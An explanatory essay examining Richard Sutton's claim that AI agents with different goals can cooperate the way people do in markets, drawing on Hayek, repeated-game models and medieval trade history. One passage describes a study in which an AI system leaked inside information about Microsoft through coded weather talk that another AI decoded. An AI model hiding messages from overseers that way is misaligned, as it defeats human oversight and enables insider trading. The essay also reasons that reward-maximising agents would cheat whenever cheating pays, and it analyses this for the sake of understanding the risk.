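# Human market economies as an analogy for societies of AI agents

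## What does Richard Sutton claim about AI agents and economies?

A market economy is a system in which many people and firms with their own aims make and exchange things, mostly without central direction. A baker and a miller can do business for thirty years without sharing the same goals in life. Since the 1980s, some computer scientists have asked whether artificial agents could coexist with each other and with people on similar terms. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as buying, selling or negotiating, with little human direction. When many such agents work for different owners towards different ends, something has to keep them from disrupting each other's plans and everybody else's.

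The obvious way to do that is for governments or developers to limit what anyone may build, how much computing power an AI system may use and which goals it may have. The alternative is to rely on the agents' own interest in getting along, as economies rely on people's. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is probably the most prominent defender of this alternative. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for founding modern reinforcement learning. Sutton also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an influential essay arguing that AI methods that scale with computing power eventually outperform methods that depend on knowledge researchers program in.

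Sutton favours what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which parties with different goals work for mutual benefit without a single authority directing them. He opposes centralised control, in which one authority restricts what people or AI systems may do.

### Agents, goals and reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), an NUS News report of Sutton's lecture at the National University of Singapore, explains that nobody tells the program which actions to take. The program pursues a set of rewards and must try different actions to discover which yield the most.

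In Sutton's scheme, an agent and the world exchange three signals, which China Daily listed in *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). The agent receives observations, takes actions, and receives a reward that measures how well it is doing. For an agent that trades electricity, the observations might be prices and weather forecasts, the actions bids, and the reward the day's profit. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Sutton considers an agent intelligent to the extent that it can predict and control its incoming signals, especially the reward. He and three colleagues had earlier proposed that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises this hypothesis.

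Sutton hopes to build agents that set themselves many smaller goals under that one overarching goal. At a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he played a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and voiced the baby's questions, such as what it could do with a piece of string and whether it could make a sound happen again. The Tech reported in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) that he wants an agent to generate its own sub-problems in the same way, in pursuit of reward. He also said that the field does not yet have the reliable continual learning this requires. His argument about cooperation therefore mainly concerns agents that do not exist yet. Most of today's agents run on large language models, which learn mostly from human text and which Sutton regards as a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

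Under these definitions, agents of a single design can have quite different goals, because their designers gave them different rewards or because different experience led them to different sub-problems. The definition of an agent also doesn't require it to care about anyone else. Other agents and people are part of the outside world that supplies its observations and rewards. Unless its reward already includes their welfare, whether it cooperates with them depends on whether cooperating increases its reward.

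### The argument from economies

Sutton has made his case mostly in talks. He gave an early version at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that people with different goals manage to coexist, and that AI agents could have similar freedom without necessarily coming into conflict. He thought it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones, and he asked who would have the authority to define them. In March 2025 he gave a talk in Prague titled *Intelligence, Cooperation, and Human Flourishing*.

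Sutton makes the comparison with economies most clearly in the talk he gave by video to the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai on 11 September 2025. According to the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2025), he said that an economy works best when people have different goals and abilities, and that agents with different goals can likewise both win through decentralised cooperation. Li (2025), in *外滩大会*, a Chinese report of the same talk, adds that Sutton called language and money the superpowers of human cooperation and said that people cooperate better than any other animal.

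Press accounts disagree on a central point, which is whether Sutton's cooperating agents share a purpose. China Daily had the agents cooperating "for a common purpose", but Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) presents decentralised cooperation as an alternative to a common purpose. The second version fits Xinmin's and makes far more sense of the analogy, because a buyer and a seller do not share a purpose and need only have a use for what the other has. The accounts also differ on who is meant to cooperate. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI* took an earlier talk to be about researchers who pursue their own AI goals, while BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* described the same talk as a proposal for people or machines. Sutton probably means all of these, since he thinks the politics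 of AI mirrors the politics of people.

In his closing keynote at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton compared calls for the centralised control of people with calls for the centralised control of AI. The first group included calls to restrict speech, impose tariffs and apply economic sanctions. The second included letters asking for a pause in development, demands to align AI systems to people's goals, limits on computing power, and "safety" in general. He found the arguments in the two cases "eerily similar" and thought that fear drives both. In Shanghai, he added that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it.

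The appeal to fear is a weak argument by itself, because people can fear a thing for good reasons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have also won the Turing Award and know the field as well as Sutton does, both warn of catastrophe. Sutton gave better reasons in Singapore two weeks after Edmonton. He said that a central authority may take too much power and abuse it, or may burden everyone with "sclerotic friction". He also said that control divides parties who could have coexisted and, in the long run, stifles cooperation, which he called "the source of all that is good in the world". These are claims about consequences, and someone who takes the dangers of AI seriously could still accept them.

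Sutton (2026) has since repeated the position briefly in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February, which again contrasts decentralised cooperation with "centralized control based on fear/safety". Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left Keen Technologies in July to found a laboratory, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The founders' long interview in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is about learning algorithms and doesn't cover the politics, apart from one exchange. When an interviewer suggested that humans would become irrelevant if the laboratory succeeded, Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all." The February abstract therefore seems to be his latest public statement of the argument.

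### The conditions Sutton attaches

Sutton acknowledges that cooperation is difficult. In Edmonton he remarked that humans often "suck" at it, and in Shanghai he said that it cannot always be achieved and that people must seek it, support it and build institutions for it. According to Li's report, these institutions include markets and governments, which make cooperation easier and punish those who disrupt it. In Toronto, Sutton exempted some systems from the freedom he was proposing. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, could remain tools, while some more advanced agents might be better thought of as citizens.

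Sutton made his most important qualification in Singapore, where he blamed people for the dangers of AI and argued for improving the environment that AI systems find themselves in, not for altering the systems. He said that people respond to their environment, and if they grow up in one "where it is not rational to cooperate, then they will not cooperate". He wants a world in which AI sees cooperation as the natural thing to do.

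The sentence is about people, but Sutton said it to make a point about AI, and it follows from his own account of what an agent is. If cheating a trading partner brings more reward than dealing honestly, and nothing bad comes of it later, an agent that maximises reward will learn to cheat, and a better learner will find this out sooner. Nothing in reinforcement learning favours honest dealing as such. So Sutton's claim is that agents with different goals will cooperate where their circumstances make cooperation the rational choice. People's circumstances often do, because people meet the same partners again, have one body and one name, can lose their savings or their liberty, and deal at a speed that others can follow. An AI agent may have none of these features. If cooperation isn't the rational choice for the agents that people actually build, Sutton's claim can be true and still give little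 reassurance.

In an interview published by IBM, Sutton describes a different route to cooperation. He compares AI systems to children, whom parents guide and teach but do not control forever. He says that children who see kindness, fairness and cooperation adopt these values, and that AI could learn in the same way. He warns that people who treat AI as an adversary risk creating systems with every reason to resist. In the Singapore lecture, agents cooperate because they benefit from it, whereas in the interview they cooperate because they have come to value it, and presumably some would continue even if they stopped benefiting. Human economies rely on both mechanisms. We don't know how far either would carry over to machines, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

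### Three claims in one analogy

People who invoke the economy in this debate may be asserting any of three things:

1. AI agents with different goals can cooperate with one another.
2. Humans are safe when they do.
3. No central authority is needed to bring this about.

Sutton tends to assert these three claims together, but they are logically separate, and the analogy supports some much better than others. They seem like one idea because all three look roughly true of people in a prosperous country with decent courts.

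The analogy best supports the claim that AI agents can cooperate with one another. Economies show that parties can cooperate without a common goal, and nothing in this reasoning obviously requires the parties to be human. It does require that each party has something the other wants and would be worse off breaking a deal than keeping it.

Cooperation among AI agents doesn't guarantee human safety, because cooperation benefits those who take part in it. Two firms can honour a contract for decades while their factory pollutes the water of a village downstream, and sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. If AI agents trade with one another, people share in the benefits only if they have something the agents want, own the agents, or live under rules that the agents have reason to respect. Sutton says that AI and human flourishing both come from decentralised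 cooperation, which would be reassuring if humans were sure to be included. In the same Shanghai talk, however, he predicted that power and resources will flow to the most intelligent agents, and that AI will in time succeed humanity. Anyone who believes this needs to explain why more intelligent agents would continue to include humans.

The claim that no central authority is needed is the weakest of the three. Read strictly, it conflicts with Sutton's own statement that governments are among the institutions that punish those who break cooperation, since a government is a central authority. A milder reading is that no authority should decide everyone's goals or hold so much power that nobody can check it. NUS News describes decentralised cooperation similarly, as authority and decision-making spread "across various levels". On this reading, Sutton doesn't object to courts, contract law or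 the police. But then he also doesn't object in principle to laws about AI, and the argument has to be about whether particular laws protect cooperation or hinder it.

### Is alignment a kind of central control?

Alignment means making an AI system's goals agree with what people want. Sutton lists it with pauses and limits on computing power, though it fits that list worst of all the items. According to Li, Sutton sees distrustful "us versus them" thinking in alignment.

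Sutton compares alignment with tariffs and sanctions, which hinder exchanges that both parties want to make. Alignment acts earlier, by shaping what one of the parties wants. Its nearest human equivalent is upbringing, and people don't usually call it centralised control when millions of parents teach their children not to steal. In the IBM interview, Sutton recommends exactly this for AI, so he seems to object there to imposing values from outside, not to agents ending up with shared values.

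Alignment also need not be centralised. A million agents could each faithfully serve a different person. Their goals would differ as much as those people's goals do, they would bargain and compete on their owners' behalf, and no authority would have chosen their purposes. This would be an economy in Sutton's sense, with every agent in it aligned. Estate agents and lawyers already work like this, imperfectly, and markets function better for it. So one can accept decentralised cooperation and still want alignment, perhaps to make that cooperation safe for people. Conversely, someone could consistently think that aligning AI to human values is hopeless or presumptuous, and therefore want a strong authority to limit how much computing power anyone can assemble.

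Sutton's complaint is strongest against one version of alignment, in which a single company or state chooses one set of values and installs it in every powerful system. In that case, he is right to ask whose values these are and to worry about the abuse of power.

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to draw a sharp line between shaping an agent and leaving it free. People enter the economy with desires that no one designed, but an artificial agent has a reward because somebody specified it or the process that produced it. That choice strongly influences what the agent will want, whatever smaller goals it later finds for itself. A developer who declines to align the agent to people's goals still has to choose a reward or a process for producing one.

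### Earlier versions of the idea

The comparison is much older than Sutton's talks. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published a set of papers that proposed running large computer systems as markets. The best known is "Markets and Computation". Pieces of software would own resources such as processor time and storage, charge one another for services and pay for what they used. Programs with urgent tasks would bid more for processor time, and the machine would eventually remove programs that could not pay rent on their storage because nobody bought their services. Prices would allocate resources in place of a central scheduler, which could never have information about what every program was for. Miller and Drexler called such systems agoric, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

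In their market, the programming language and operating system stopped each program from taking or altering what another held. Theft and violence were impossible, so programs could compete only by offering better terms. Sutton's market lacks this protection, since agents on the open internet can look for a weakness in someone else's server.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, later extended the idea from software to minds. Its *Foresight Intelligent Cooperation Group* (2021) describes voluntary cooperation as a way for different intelligences to pursue diverse goals peacefully. *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter from the institute, develops the argument further. It claims that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, which combines its members' abilities to solve problems that none could solve alone and increasingly favours dealings that leave each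 party better off by its own standards. The chapter proposes admitting AI systems into that arrangement instead of building one all-powerful AI with the right values. It argues that even the expectation of such an AI would be dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed a rival was about to control one would have reason to strike first.

Foresight also gives a reason for agents to keep the rules, whereas Sutton mostly expresses a hope that they will. An agent that is one small player among many depends on the common framework to get what it wants from the others, so it has an interest in upholding that framework. This reason holds only while every player stays small, which is why the chapter praises the United States constitution for setting institutions against one another to avoid tyranny, even though this slowed them down. The chapter also quotes Drexler's suggestion from the 1980s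 that AI systems could control other AI systems, much as institutions control institutions.

The chapter discusses more openly than Sutton what might not carry over from human economies to AI agents. Written contracts cannot cover every case, and among people shame and reputation fill the gaps. People are also poor at faking because their feelings show, but an artificial agent may not give itself away like this. The chapter cites a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system held damaging inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about buying the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers found this cryptic, but another AI system decoded it and gave investment advice accordingly. Foresight calls traders with an unlimited ability to fake "frightening", because it attributes much of civilisation's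 stability to the limits on human faking.

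## How do markets get people with different goals to cooperate?

Two people with different goals will cooperate only if both stand to gain and something keeps each from cheating once the other has done their part. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem of cooperation similarly, as a situation where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. In a market, the gain comes from trade, and prices guide people towards it. The hope of further business, the fear of a bad reputation and the law all discourage cheating. Economists mostly agree about trade and prices, but much less about how honest traders would be without a government. Sutton's case against central control depends heavily on the answer.

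### Gains from trade

Suppose that in an hour A can make either 10 units of a good X or 10 units of a good Y, while B can make either 1 X or 2 Y. A is faster at both but can still gain by trading with B. David Ricardo, an English economist, explained why in 1817. The gain from trade depends on how much of one good each person gives up to make the other.

| | X per hour | Y per hour | X given up for each Y |
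|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

B gives up less X for each Y than A does, so B has a comparative advantage in Y. Suppose they trade at 0.75 X per Y. B spends an hour making 2 Y and trades them for 1.5 X, which is half an X more than B could have made in that hour. A would have needed twelve minutes to make those 2 Y. A can use that time to make 2 X instead, so after giving B 1.5 X, A also gains half an X.

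Two sides can both benefit from a trade and still disagree over how to split the gain. A and B both gain at any price between 0.5 and 1, but A wants a lower price and B wants a higher one. At 0.95 nearly all the gain goes to B, and at 0.55 nearly all of it goes to A.

The gain comes entirely from the difference between them. If B made 1 X or 1 Y an hour, each would give up one X to make one Y, and no price could leave both better off. Differences in taste work the same way. Two people who each own an apple and a pear can both gain by swapping if one prefers apples and the other prefers pears. This supports Sutton's claim that an economy works best if people have different goals and abilities.

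People sometimes read too much into this example. B does better by trading than by working alone, but 1.5 X an hour may still be too little to live on. The example also assumes that A's time is scarce. A buys from B because twelve minutes spent on Y are twelve minutes not spent on X. This is true of any person, but perhaps not of software that its owner can copy at will. Finally, the calculation assumes that both hand over what they promised.

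### Prices and scattered knowledge

Nobody in a real economy knows what everyone can make and what they would give up to make it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that this is the main problem an economy has to solve. If one person had all the facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, but the facts are scattered among many people in pieces that often contradict each other. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about openings that will be gone next week.

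Hayek accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He didn't think a central board could have the shipper's kind of knowledge, because the board would have to receive it as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. He concluded that the people on the spot must decide. But they know little beyond their own surroundings, so they need some way to fit their plans to everyone else's.

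Prices are one way markets get people with different goals to cooperate. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin has appeared somewhere in the world, or a source of tin has failed. Users of tin don't need to know which happened; they see a higher price and use less. Makers of substitutes see more demand, and so do makers of substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

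A third producer, C, joins the example of X and Y and can make 4 X or 5 Y an hour. At a price of 0.75 X per Y, an hour of making Y earns C only 3.75 X, so C makes X. Then someone finds a new use for Y, and the price rises to 0.9 X. An hour of making Y now earns C 4.5 X, so C switches to Y. C helps relieve the shortage of Y without having heard of it or caring about the people who were short.

Hayek's language closely resembles Sutton's. He says that everyone plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole economy or many people plan separately for themselves. His essay is probably the best argument for leaving goals and production decisions to the parties, but it has little to do with theft or fraud. Hayek assumes that people get goods such as tin by paying for them, so a reader could accept everything in his essay and still want a large police force.

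### Repeated dealing

In a trade, one side usually delivers or pays first, and the other could then keep both the goods and the money. Economists model this temptation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each trader chooses between honesty and cheating without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one trader's payoffs, and the other trader faces the same ones.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
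|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 3 | 0 |
| Trader cheats | 5 | 1 |

Cheating brings a trader 5 instead of 3 if the partner is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. In a single deal, two traders who care only about their payoffs will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had been honest.

Now suppose that they expect to deal again and again, and that each of them is honest until the other cheats, but never afterwards. Whether this keeps them honest depends on the discount factor, written δ. It is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a trader values the next round of dealing against the present one, including the chance that there is a next round. A trader who stays honest gets 3 in every round, which is worth

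3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A trader who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays at least as well if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what cheating gains in the first round, and the bottom is how much the cheat's income falls afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.6, honesty is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

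The chance of another round matters as much as patience. A merchant who values next year's profit at 95 per cent of this year's, and thinks the partner is 60 per cent likely to still be in business, has a discount factor of 0.57 and deals honestly. If that likelihood falls to 50 per cent, the discount factor drops below 0.5 and the merchant cheats. So partners have reason to be careful with a firm that looks likely to close.

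When the condition holds, honesty can last, but it may not. Two traders who always cheat each other have no reason to stop, however patient they are, because the first to try honesty gets 0. A known final round can also undermine honesty. Both will cheat in it, so neither has anything to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Honesty also takes more patience to sustain when traders forgive cheating. Under a rule called tit for tat, a trader begins honestly and then copies the partner's previous move. A trader who cheats against this rule and then returns to honesty loses only one round's income, so with these payoffs the discount factor has to be at least two-thirds for honesty to last.

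### Reputation among people who rarely meet

Most buyers don't deal with the same seller for decades. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proved that traders can be kept honest without such long relationships, provided they learn who has cheated. In their model, traders keep changing partners, and a trader who has cheated somebody is cheated by the next one. In practice, the next trader would more likely refuse to deal. With the payoffs above, this works if the discount factor is at least two-thirds, the same threshold as with one permanent partner, so being known to everyone disciplines a trader just as well.

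But Milgrom and colleagues proved that if traders know nothing of one another's past and never meet twice, every trader cheats at every opportunity.

Avner Greif, an economic historian at Stanford, thought he had found a community whose members kept each other informed. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded from Spain to Constantinople in the eleventh century. Historians know them from letters stored in a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Cairo saved a great deal by having an agent sell his goods in Palermo, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

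Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired only members, and nobody hired an agent who had cheated a member. An agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat himself, so cheats lost the group's protection as well as its business. Greif also explained why merchants whom a cheat had not harmed would refuse to hire him. An honest agent expects years of commissions that he would risk by cheating, but an agent whom nobody else will hire has little to lose and would need higher pay to stay honest, so it is cheaper to hire someone else.

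Policing trade through reputation requires that everybody hears about everybody, which gets harder as trade grows. Milgrom and colleagues proposed that merchants at the medieval fairs reduced this problem by keeping records in one place. Their model has a judge who cannot force anyone to do anything. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. If the other party then cheats, the merchant can pay to bring a case, but only if he checked the record beforehand. The judge awards damages. The cheat may refuse to pay them, but the judge then records the debt, and nobody who checks the record will trade with him.

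Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which cheating is very tempting. If an honest deal brings a profit of 1, cheating brings 7. The fee for checking is 1/3, bringing a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. With a discount factor of 0.9, a merchant's future honest business is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 6. A penalty of 6 cancels the extra profit from cheating, and the victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. The cheat pays because he would lose as much by leaving the fair, but he would leave rather than pay a larger penalty.

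The scheme therefore breaks down if merchants have little future business to lose, or if their wealth is hard to hand over, as land and family connections are. It also depends on the judge. Milgrom and colleagues show that a judge who threatens to damage honest merchants' reputations can lose more in fees than he extorts, but they found it hardest to stop him from taking bribes from real offenders to hide their debts. Reputation also works best if one system covers nearly everyone, because with rival fairs a merchant could cheat at a small one and then return to a big one where he was still in good standing.

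### Property, courts and police

A court that can seize goods or imprison people changes the payoffs in a single deal. In the payoff table, cheating an honest partner brings 2 more than honesty. If a court catches half of all cheats and fines them 5, a cheat loses 2.5 on average, so honesty brings more even if the two never meet again, and the discount factor no longer matters. A traveller can then buy from a stranger, or a bank can lend for twenty years to someone it will never lend to again, as long as the court can find the defendant and the defendant has 5 to lose.

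Property law helps establish the basic conditions for trade. Before B can sell goods to A, people have to accept that the goods belong to B, and A has to be worse off taking them than buying them. Police and courts can also protect people outside a deal. For example, villagers can sue a factory owner who pollutes their water, whereas merchants who boycott cheats protect only other merchants.

### Do markets need a state?

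Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that agreements need an enforcer. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that whoever does their part of an agreement first has no assurance that the other will do theirs afterwards, and that promises are only words without a common power to compel them both. Such a power is the core of what we now call a state, the organisation that holds a monopoly on legitimate force in a territory.

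Douglass North, one of the three economists behind the model of the fairs, also made the state central to his wider work. He described it as the organisation with a comparative advantage in violence, which it uses to define and enforce property rights. He held that personal ties and reputation can support small-scale exchange, but that a modern economy, where most dealings are between strangers, needs a third party that can enforce contracts cheaply.

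Mancur Olson, another economist, explained why anyone with that much force would protect traders. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out does better to take a regular share, because people who keep part of their harvest will plant again. He also gains by protecting them and building roads. Olson's ruler also has a discount factor, so one who expects to fall next year does better to seize everything now. Olson also noticed that simple markets exist almost everywhere, including under very bad governments. Street traders need little from a court, since goods and money change hands on the spot. Long loans, insurance and heavy investment are much rarer where courts are bad.

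Medieval merchants seemed to be the best evidence that trade can work without a state to enforce contracts, which is why historians have argued about them. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that merchants developed their own code, the "law merchant", before there were states to enforce contracts over long distances. In their view, states later made enforcement cheaper but did not create it. Others took the medieval trade fairs as proof that traders can police themselves.

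The greatest of medieval Europe's trade fairs took place six times a year in the French county of Champagne, where Italian merchants brought spices and Flemish merchants brought cloth. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that government was involved throughout. In 1148 a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to the fair at Provins, and the count of Champagne demanded compensation from the regent of France, writing that such an injury threatened "the ruin of my fairs". Later counts made treaties with neighbouring princes to keep the roads safe. They ran four levels of public courts, and from the 1170s they appointed wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

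The legal historian Emily Kadens reached a similar view of merchant law in general. She argued (2004) that merchants' customs worked inside a framework of public police power and might have failed without it. In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), she added that most widely shared commercial law came from contracts and statutes, and that custom mostly stayed local. Merchants managed without a universal code because brokers in each town helped them with local practice.

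The critics seem to have the stronger historical case about Champagne. Even Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating, and they present their model as a simplification that doesn't describe any particular place. The model still proves that a good record system can keep trade honest under the conditions they state, but it isn't evidence that merchants ever managed this without anyone nearby who could use force.

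But the critics' evidence doesn't fit Hobbes very well either. Merchants in Champagne could choose among the count's courts, town courts and at times a church court, and Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged fair judgments. When an official in Artois imprisoned a travelling merchant, the fair wardens had no soldiers there, so they threatened to ban everyone from Artois from the fairs. This was the kind of boycott Greif describes, but organised by a government. The count protected foreigners largely because he would lose income if the fairs failed, so repeated dealing helped to keep him honest as an enforcer.

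The dispute over the Maghribi traders has been more bitter and is harder to settle. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, denied that Greif's coalition had existed. The traders registered partnerships in Jewish courts and sometimes went on to Muslim ones, and the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make debtors pay. They also formed partnerships with Muslims, who could not have belonged to a closed Jewish group. News was slow and unreliable. Two brothers in Algeria were still writing to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. A merchant in Palermo went into partnership with a man despite what people said about him, which is hard to reconcile with a strict boycott.

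Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had always acknowledged the courts, and that the question was whether they could keep a distant agent honest. He counted the relevant lawsuits in the sources his critics cited and found only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also defended his best-known example, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. After a rumour that Abūn had embezzled another trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent, and he complained that nobody would do business with him. Greif's critics pointed to a letter in which Abūn mentions accusations made in "court", but according to Greif, the original word means any hall where people gather.

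Finding only four lawsuits in a large collection of letters counts against the idea that courts routinely policed agents. However, lawsuits would also be rare if courts worked well, because people who know they would lose usually pay before they are sued. Greif also notes that his critics changed their argument. In 2008 they thought the letters showed widespread use of legal enforcement, and later they argued that the surviving letters are too unrepresentative to measure it. In the later version, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, and conclude that the traders combined reputation with law. Greif agrees that they used both. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much they relied on each, and whether the group as a whole punished offenders or each trader simply dropped the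 partners who had cheated him.

Studies of commons, such as pastures and fisheries that many people use and each is tempted to overuse, give better evidence for order without a ruler. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, challenged the common view that only private ownership or government control could save them. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reported that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world contradict the presumption that governments always manage these resources better than their users do. In experiments, people who could talk to one another took less from the shared resource and earned more together, even though nothing bound them to what they said.

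In her earlier book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom looked for what the lasting arrangements had in common. She found that their users knew exactly who belonged, watched one another, punished first offences lightly and had an easy way to settle disputes. This is strong evidence against the claim that order must always come from above. But these users were mostly neighbours who would share the same water for the rest of their lives. Ostrom also found that it helped if governments at least recognised the users' right to make their own rules, so even these villages rarely managed entirely without the state.

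In human markets, then, decisions about what to make and whom to deal with are very decentralised, but the right to use force is much less so. This fits the milder version of Sutton's claim, which leaves room for courts and police. It doesn't support the idea of an economy of powerful agents with no enforcer, because historians have not found a large human economy that worked for long without one.

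### What the mechanisms take for granted

Trade, reputation and law work as well as they do partly because of facts about human beings that economists rarely state. These facts are so universal among people that a theory of human markets can usually ignore them.

Each person has only so many hours, which is why people need each other. A trader's record is also tied to one body and one name. A cheat can move to another town and change his name, but he leaves behind his customers, his relations and perhaps his trade. This matters because the judge in the model of the fairs can do nothing about a debtor who returns under a new identity.

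They also act at a similar pace. News crossed the Mediterranean slowly in the eleventh century, but goods did too, so a dishonest agent could cheat only a few times before people heard. With the payoffs in the table and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent does better by cheating than by staying honest only if he gets away with it for at least seven rounds.

Few people know when they will die, and this helps them cooperate. If everyone knew which deal would be their last, they would have less reason to be honest in it, and expecting this could undermine cooperation in all the earlier deals. People who may deal again have a reason to keep cooperating, as do those who care about children or firms that will outlive them. Because life is limited, prison is also a strong deterrent, since five years is a large part of the time anyone has left, and no merchant or king can outwait everybody else.

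Punishments work because nearly everyone has something to lose. A fine works only on someone with savings, prison only on someone with a body to lock up, and a boycott only on someone who wants to keep trading. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, a merchant pays the penalty a judge sets because his future business is worth more to him. If he had no future business to lose, the judge couldn't make him pay.

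People are also roughly equal in strength. Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe alone. In the example of X and Y, A pays B 1.5 X for the product of an hour's work. If A is selfish, this makes sense only while taking the goods would cost more than that, counting the risk that B fights back or finds allies. Among people it usually would, but when it doesn't, trade can give way to conquest and slavery, as it has in the past.

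Finally, people inherit social feelings, and upbringing strengthens them. Many are honest when nobody is watching, and many will pay to punish a cheat they will never meet again. These feelings may partly explain why talk alone helped in Ostrom's experiments, since a purely selfish player would have ignored it. Such feelings appear throughout the Maghribi letters. In the 1020s or 1030s, an agent named Mûsâ ben Hisdâ learned that his employer had believed a rumour about him. He replied "with a heart laden with anxiety" and reminded the employer what kind of person he had always been and what family he came from. He had commissions to lose, but his letter suggests that he was also hurt.

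## What changes when a trader can be copied?

Training an apprentice baker takes years, and the apprentice never turns out quite like the master. The owner of an AI agent can copy it by starting another instance of the same model, which begins with the same abilities and dispositions. Richard Sutton counts this among the great advantages of digital minds. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he pointed out that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas an AI could do it once and pass the result on to the next one as a starting point.

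Human markets have never had traders who could be copied. Copying removes the natural limit on the number of workers, lets a cheater return under a new identity, and makes traders more alike. It also makes some kinds of cooperation easier, including some that people may not want.

### Wages when workers are software

In the example of X and Y, A makes 10 X or 10 Y an hour, B makes 1 X or 2 Y, and A buys from B because A's time is limited. Now suppose A is an AI agent that anyone can rent for $1 an hour, in as many copies as they like. Competition between the copies' owners lowers the price of each X or Y to 10 cents. B can sell an hour's output, 2 Y, for 20 cents and buy 2 X, while working alone B could make only 1 X in that hour. So comparative advantage still holds, and B even gets a better rate than before, when 2 Y bought only 1.5 X at 0.75 X per Y.

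B can't live on X, even though both sides can gain by trading. If food and rent cost $20 a day, B must work 100 hours to pay for one day. A bookkeeper earns even less if a copy can do an hour of their work in six minutes, because no employer will pay more than 10 cents for that hour.

The economist Robin Hanson has studied this problem since the 1990s by considering brain emulations, or "ems", programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Nobody has built one, but most of his reasoning about wages requires only that the worker is software. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he expected emulations to multiply quickly and wages to fall, but total wealth to rise. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, somebody has a reason to start another, which pushes wages down and hardware rents up until the two are equal.

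Hanson later told Gizmodo that a copied worker would earn the rent of its hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. Dividing the training cost affects skilled work most. If it costs $10 million to train an agent in tax law, and a million copies each work 1,000 hours, training adds one cent to the hourly wage. A human tax lawyer has to recover the whole cost of law school from one career.

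Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib reprints. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that if population can grow faster than output, wages fall until people can barely survive. He was wrong about the next two centuries, when output in industrial countries grew faster than population. But copies could multiply as fast as their owners can find chips to run them on.

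Wages might rise before they fall. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a first period in which computers do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. They make people more productive at everything else, so wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be poor evidence that wages won't fall later.

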